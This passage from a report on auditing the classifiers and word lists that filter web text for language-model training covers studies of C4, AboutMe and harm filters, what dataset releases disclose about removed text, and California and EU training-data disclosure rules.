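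Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) published a newer version, *AltRA-Test*, in November. It works even when different people rate different documents, as is common in crowdsourcing. A program repeatedly draws documents at random, takes three human labels for each, and swaps one for the model's. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha with and without the swap. The model passes if the test can rule out a drop in alpha of more than a tenth of the human disagreement, 1 − α.

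One study tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Even with the best prompt for each model, only 95 of 201 combinations passed. The results on harmful or contested text were mixed.

| Task | Alpha among people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse of chatbots by users | 0.72 | Gemini 3.1 Pro passed and raised alpha to 0.75 |
| Severity of hate speech | 0.53 | None of 11 models passed; the highest alpha after a swap was 0.51 |
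| Safety of chatbot replies (DICES) | 0.20 | Four of 11 models passed |

On hate speech, the best model's fall from 0.53 to 0.51 was within the permitted loss of about 0.05. It seems to have failed because 300 items were too few to rule out a loss above that limit. A model can also pass as a typical rater while being a poor substitute for raters in some groups. When Omar and colleagues ran the test on the chatbot replies separately in 13 demographic groups, only one of the four models, Gemma 3 12B, passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

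The test is also of little use when people barely agree. In simulations, a model that labelled at random never passed when alpha among people was between 0.1 and 0.2, but passed most of the time when alpha was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2, which is right where the DICES ratings fall. They find that about 100 items are often enough, but keep-or-remove decisions need more. With 200 items and two possible labels, 82% of the simulated models that were better than the human raters passed, compared with at least 98% when there were four or more labels.

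Neither test can detect a mistake that the raters and the model share. If raters who don't know a dialect label it offensive, a model that also labels it offensive will agree closely with them.

A model can also pass the test and still give totals that an auditor can't trust. The model in the example above disagrees with people on only 1.5% of documents, so it would easily pass the 2025 test in its unweighted form. But used on its own, it would overstate the amount of harmful text by about half.

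## What do developers publish about the text they remove?

Every audit described so far needed somebody who could read what a filter had rejected, or at least run the filter. An outsider who wants to repeat one needs five things:

1. The pool, meaning the documents exactly as they reached the filter. A list of web addresses is a poor substitute, because the way software extracts text from a page can change the score, as it did in the Arabic study.
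2. A score for every document, kept or removed, so that the auditor can count the documents in each score band.
3. The classifier, with its version and threshold, to test how it scores reworded pages and to rescore old samples after an update.
4. The removed text, or a random sample of it. Without this nobody can estimate the precision of a harm filter or the recall of a quality filter.
5. The human labels, one per rater rather than one per document, with the instructions the raters followed.

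A public pool and a public classifier can together replace published scores and removed text, because anyone can rerun the classifier on the pool. An auditor can score a random million documents instead of the whole crawl. A score band that holds 1% of the crawl will then supply about 10,000 of them, enough to estimate the band's size to within about 2%. At the speed Penedo and colleagues report for the FineWeb-Edu classifier, one H100 chip would score a million pages of 1,000 tokens each in less than half an hour.

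### C4 with and without its word list

Google researchers built C4 from a single web crawl from April 2019. They published their scripts but not the text, and running the scripts cost thousands of dollars. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) put three versions of C4 online and did the first thorough study of what the cleaning had removed.

| Version of C4 | Documents | Tokens |
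|---|---|---|
| English pages before cleaning | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Cleaned, but without the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| Cleaned, with the word list | 365 million | 156 billion |

The word list is the Shutterstock list from the audit of flagged sentences. Its original purpose was to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete.

The last two versions differ only in the word list, which removed about 30 million documents (8%) and 42 billion tokens (21%). The removed pages therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the pages that stayed. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word, so the list partly selects against long pages.

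Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, health, law or politics. The clusters don't show how many removals were mistakes, because nobody read the documents one by one. A cluster can include documents that differ from its main topic, such as pornographic spam among health pages or contraception advice among sexual ones.

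They also searched for 22 kinds of identity term, covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. For each, they calculated the pointwise mutual information between the term and removal,

log [ P(term and removed) / (P(term) × P(removed)) ],

which is zero when pages with the term are removed as often as any other page. Terms for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had the strongest link with removal, well ahead of racial and ethnic terms. This measure ranks the terms but does not give a removal rate for each.

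The researchers read a sample of 50 removed documents and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or not sexual. If they read 50 for each word, as the percentages suggest, the exact 95% confidence intervals are about 12% to 36% and 23% to 51%. By their judgment, the word list was right to remove most of these pages, a far better result than the two students found for flagged sentences. It still removed many pages on subjects such as same-sex marriage.

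The best-known result concerns dialect. A model trained on 60 million tweets assigned each document to one of four varieties of English.

| Most likely variety | Share removed by the word list | Share of the final C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The gap in removal rates is large, but it explains little of why the first two varieties are so rare in C4. Judging from these figures, African American English made up only about 0.11% of the documents even before the word list was applied. Most of the scarcity has other causes, which may include the variety's rarity on the web, the crawl, earlier cleaning steps or the dialect model's failure to detect the variety on web pages.

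The 42% removal rate may also be too high for the dialect as a whole. The dialect model identifies a variety by its words, and the list bans at least one reclaimed slur that many Black Americans use among themselves. If the model treats that slur as a sign of the dialect, the same word can both place a page in the group and get it removed. Removing such pages is still a loss, but pages in the dialect that the model missed may have had a much lower removal rate.

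Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to filter crawled text, and argue that documentation of a crawled dataset should describe the excluded text as well as the included text. Their own analysis of excluded text covers only what the word list removed. The other cleaning steps removed about 64% of the documents and 86% of the tokens. Much of that was presumably menus and fragments, but they did not examine whose text it was.

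### Whose websites the filters drop

Vocabulary is an unreliable guide to who wrote a web page, but many websites have a page where the owners describe themselves. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected such pages from 10.3 million sites in 24 crawls from 2020 to 2023, and paired each with a random page from the same site. They used software to extract each site's topic and country, whether it belonged to a person or an organisation, and the person's occupation or other social role. In a check of 200 sites, the country labels were 91% accurate.

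The team then ran ten filters on the paired pages. Six were quality filters, including a copy of the classifier used for GPT-3, and four detected whether a page is in English. Developers use these filters with many different thresholds, so for most of the filters Lucy and colleagues compared two cases: removing the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, and keeping only the highest-scoring 10%. A filter that scored all groups alike would remove 10% of every group in the first case and keep 10% in the second.

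The copy of GPT-3's classifier removed 33% of home inspectors' pages in the first case and kept 38% of correspondents' pages in the second. A classifier trained to recognise pages linked from Reddit kept 43% of game developers' pages. Several classifiers gave high scores to pages about news, research and film, and low scores to pages about houses, cleaning services and fashion. In a regression that included topic, region, length and type of owner, topic often had the strongest effect, especially on quality scores. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower.

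Some expected biases did not appear. Lucy and colleagues had predicted that filters would favour the polished writing of organisations, but every filter favoured pages by individuals. The rules from DeepMind's Gopher model, for instance, removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations' pages. A country's wealth also had no significant relationship with the scores of its pages.

The language detectors produced the clearest geographical gap. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the low-scoring pages were in English but full of product names or foreign place names, which the detectors mistook for another language. Others had the same text in English and Chinese. A rater would call it an error to remove the first kind. For the second kind, the answer depends on the rubric, because it is reasonable to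 leave a half-Chinese page out of an English dataset, though it would be useful in a multilingual one.

The collection started with pages that another language detector had already scored as probably English, so the gap in a raw crawl may well be wider. Sites without a self-description are missing from the collection.

AboutMe measures which pages filters remove but doesn't compare those removals with human judgments. The team read 20 random pages from heavily filtered topics and found that those with low English scores were mostly lists of products and their specifications. Many raters would probably discard those too. The released pages come with their owners' occupations and countries, so another team could test for miscalibration directly by having people rate home inspectors' and correspondents' pages that got the same filter score.

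### Fifty-five technical reports and seven filters

Lucy and colleagues had to rebuild the filters from published descriptions, some of which were too vague to copy exactly. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models to see how common such gaps are. They found eight ways of keeping harmful text out, including word lists, toxicity classifiers, lists of blocked websites and training only on trusted sources. Most developers do not publish the scripts needed to repeat the filtering. The report on Google's Gemma states only that the developers used rules and classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content. The survey lists the reports on DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2 and Mixtral among those that mention no method.

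According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, several developers described their filters in detail and released accompanying data after 2021, but later reports became vaguer, with Dolma and RedPajama as exceptions. Their survey drew its models mostly from leaderboards, and the newest it lists are from 2024. Some developers have since disclosed more. The reports on Apertus, Olmo 3 and Beam all give the share of at least one body of text that a filter removed.

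The same paper tests seven filters on five samples of about 103,000 documents each from the August 2024 crawl. The researchers searched for names of people with a Wikidata entry and used the entry to identify each person's gender and origin. The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter removed. "Post-colonial" covers people from former colonies and certain minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

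| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Dolma's fastText classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Quality classifier trained on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
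| Quality classifier trained on OpenWebText | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

For each of the five harm filters, the group with the highest removal rate is a group of women. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters systematically make women more underrepresented. They are right about the direction, but the effect is small. Women account for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering and, by the figures in the table, 21.2% after the Shutterstock list, which removes the most. The OpenWebText classifier would raise their share to 24.7%. The Shutterstock list would probably do more damage in practice, because the test removed single sentences, whereas C4's developers removed whole pages.

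Part of the gap also comes from text that the filters are meant to remove. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters flagged, but was not in the top five before filtering. The researchers acknowledge that removing such text is not necessarily bad.

The toxicity classifiers often flagged different sentences. Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649 and profanity-check flagged 2,155, but only about 950 sentences were flagged by both. That is 35.8% of the sentences Dolma's classifier flagged, and a quarter of those that either one flagged. The difference in totals cannot explain this, since profanity-check could have flagged up to 81% of the sentences Dolma's classifier did. Different thresholds may explain some of it. Perspective API flagged only 459 sentences, and profanity-check also flagged 90% of them.

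Stranisci and Hardmeier also checked whether quality filters remove harmful text as a side effect. The OpenWebText classifier kept 69.3% of the sentences that any harm filter had flagged, compared with 55% of all sentences. The Wikipedia classifier kept 85% of all sentences and either 90.5% or 93.5% of flagged ones; the paper gives the first figure in a table and the second in the text, and it is unclear which is correct. Both classifiers therefore kept flagged sentences more often than others, and filtering with the OpenWebText classifier would raise the share of flagged text by about a quarter. This is probably because every sentence in the test names a well-known person, and a newspaper's account of a celebrity's trial, for example, is both well written and full of words that harm filters flag. No person rated these sentences, but Stranisci and other colleagues added human raters in the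 2026 audit.

### What current releases contain

The next table covers six well-known releases. "Removed text" means text that the main filter rejected. An outsider can often recover this text by comparing two public versions.

| Release | Removed text | Filter or scores | Ratings of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Yes, by comparing versions | Public word list, no scores | None |
| RefinedWeb | No, only a 600-billion-token extract of the kept text | Rules described in the paper | None |
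| DataComp-LM | Yes, in a pool of 240 trillion tokens | Public classifier, scores for kept documents | 499 by people, with agreement figures in the paper |
| FineWeb-Edu | Yes, in FineWeb | Public classifier, scores for kept pages | 460,000 by the teacher model |
| FineWeb2 and JQL | Yes, in separate files | Three public classifiers | 511 by people |
| Dolma 3 | Yes, in a pool of about 9 trillion tokens | Pages grouped by quality score | None |

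Outsiders can audit quality filters fairly easily. Anyone able to pay raters could estimate the recall of the FineWeb-Edu classifier without Hugging Face's help. Harm filters are much harder to audit. Apart from what C4's word list removed, the removed text in the table is mostly text that a quality filter or a formatting rule rejected, and none of the human ratings are of text that a harm filter flagged. The main evidence for the accuracy of RefinedWeb's website blocklist is the developers' own hand check. The 2026 audit is an exception because the team released its flagged sentences, but these came from the researchers' own run of the filters, not from any developer's discarded text.

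"The pool" also means something different in each row. FineWeb and the Dolma 3 pool contain only text that had already passed blocklists, language detection and hand-written rules. An auditor who starts from them can measure the last filter but not the earlier ones, which can remove far more text, as the C4 figures show.

Reflection's report on Beam gives the amount of text before and after its main filtering steps, which is more than most developers publish. Token totals don't show which pages were removed, though, since two filters that each remove 55% of the tokens can remove quite different pages.

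### Reasons to withhold removed text

Publishing everything a harm filter removes would sometimes be a crime, for example if it included sexual images of children or, in many countries, text that incites terrorism. Other text is legal to publish but dangerous when collected in bulk. Anyone can already search Common Crawl for instructions on making weapons, but a file of text flagged by a weapons filter would save them most of the searching. At the 1.5% precision estimated earlier for a crawl where one document in 1,000 is harmful, harmful documents would still be 15 times as common in the flagged text as in the crawl.

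Privacy and copyright are weaker reasons to withhold removed text when developers already publish the text they keep. Dodge and colleagues think C4 itself likely contains personal information and copyrighted works. Removed text can contain more personal information, though, because some harm filters, including SafeLM, screen for it. A downloadable copy also stays in circulation after the person it concerns has the original page deleted. Lucy and colleagues ask anyone who uses their data to report only aggregate results and to paraphrase examples. They add that exclusion is not always harmful, since some site owners would rather not have their writing in a training set.

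Publishing a filter also helps people who want to get past it. In Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's experiment, rewording alone moved some pages across the FineWeb-Edu threshold, and a spammer could put far more effort into each page. This is a reason not to publish a classifier before the crawl it will score. The reason is weaker once the developer has trained the model, because new spam cannot enter an old crawl, but the developer may want to use the same classifier again.

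The size of the removed text is a more ordinary obstacle to publishing it. The uncleaned C4 is 2.3 terabytes compressed, and the final version is 0.3 terabytes. At the same compressed size per token, the 101 trillion tokens of general English text that Reflection started with would take up roughly 165 terabytes.

Developers can meet most of these objections without keeping everything secret. For a quality filter, they can publish each page's Common Crawl identifier, its score, and whether the filter kept it, without publishing the text. An auditor can then draw a stratified sample and fetch only the few thousand pages that people will read. This avoids distributing other people's work, though the auditor has to repeat the developer's text extraction to reproduce the classifier's input. Publishing the same data for a weapons filter is a bad idea, because a list of addresses sorted by score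 is a better guide to dangerous pages than the text itself would be.

Aggregate tables are safer to publish. If a developer has had people label a stratified sample, readers can recalculate prevalence, precision, recall and their margins of error from three numbers per score band: the documents in the band, the documents labelled, and the positives found. The same table for each language or topic would reveal uneven errors. The calculations in the first section relied on counts that Hugging Face published for FineWeb-Edu, although a model supplied those labels. Readers can't use such a table to check whether the labels are sensible or whether the sample was random.

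An outside auditor could check both by working inside the developer's systems and taking away only totals. This suits dangerous text best, but the developer could alter the data before the visit. To guard against that, the developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full list of documents and scores before the auditor chooses a random sample. The developer then cannot swap a document or change its score without changing the fingerprint. The fingerprint does not prove that the list was complete, so the auditor would also need to check whether some pages from the original crawl appear in it.

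### What the law asks for

Since 1 January 2026, California's Civil Code section 3111, enacted as AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to post documentation on their training data. The ninth of the twelve topics it lists is whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the datasets, and for what purpose. A statement that the developer removed harmful and low-quality text would seem to answer that question. None of the twelve topics covers what a filter removed, how much, or how accurately.

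Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 over California's training data disclosure law, arguing that training datasets are trade secrets and "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). A judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law for xAI. At the appeal hearing on 18 November, the panel appeared sceptical of the company's case (Atkins, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, 2026). The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the duty to publish remained in force (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). The disclosures that OpenAI and xAI have posted name only broad groups of sources, such as public internet data.

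The trade-secret argument is stronger for lists of sources than for error rates. A competitor who learns that a filter has a recall of 84% still doesn't know which websites the developer crawled or how to build the filter. A full set of scores would reveal much more, since a competitor could train a copy of the classifier on them.

The European Union's AI Act goes further than California's law by making a form compulsory. Every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market, including open-source models, must complete the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The Commission's *General FAQ* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to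 comply.

Three parts of the template come close to filtering:

- The overview asks for the size and general character of the training data after pre-processing, so removed text is outside its scope. The size is a choice of three ranges, the middle one running from one billion to ten trillion tokens. A developer could discard nine tenths of its text without leaving that range.
- For large public datasets, a category that includes copies of Common Crawl, a provider that used only part of a dataset has to indicate its general approach to selecting that part. This is the closest the template comes to asking about quality filters.
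- A section on illegal content asks for a general description of measures such as blocklists, keywords and classifiers. It excludes data selection meant to make the model more capable, and providers do not have to reveal specific details of their internal practices. Filters for text that is offensive but legal fall outside it too.

Providers that run their own crawlers also have to list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content, or fewer for small companies. But the list covers only domains whose content the provider used for training, so a website that a filter removed entirely doesn't have to appear.

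The template does not require a removal rate, a threshold, a sample of removed text or any measure of accuracy. The European Commission explains that it wanted to protect the details of exactly how providers curate their data. It also says that one aim of the summary is to help companies building on a model assess the diversity of its training data, which is hard to do without knowing what the filters removed. The template ends with an optional box for other information about data processing, where providers could include a table of score bands with human labels.
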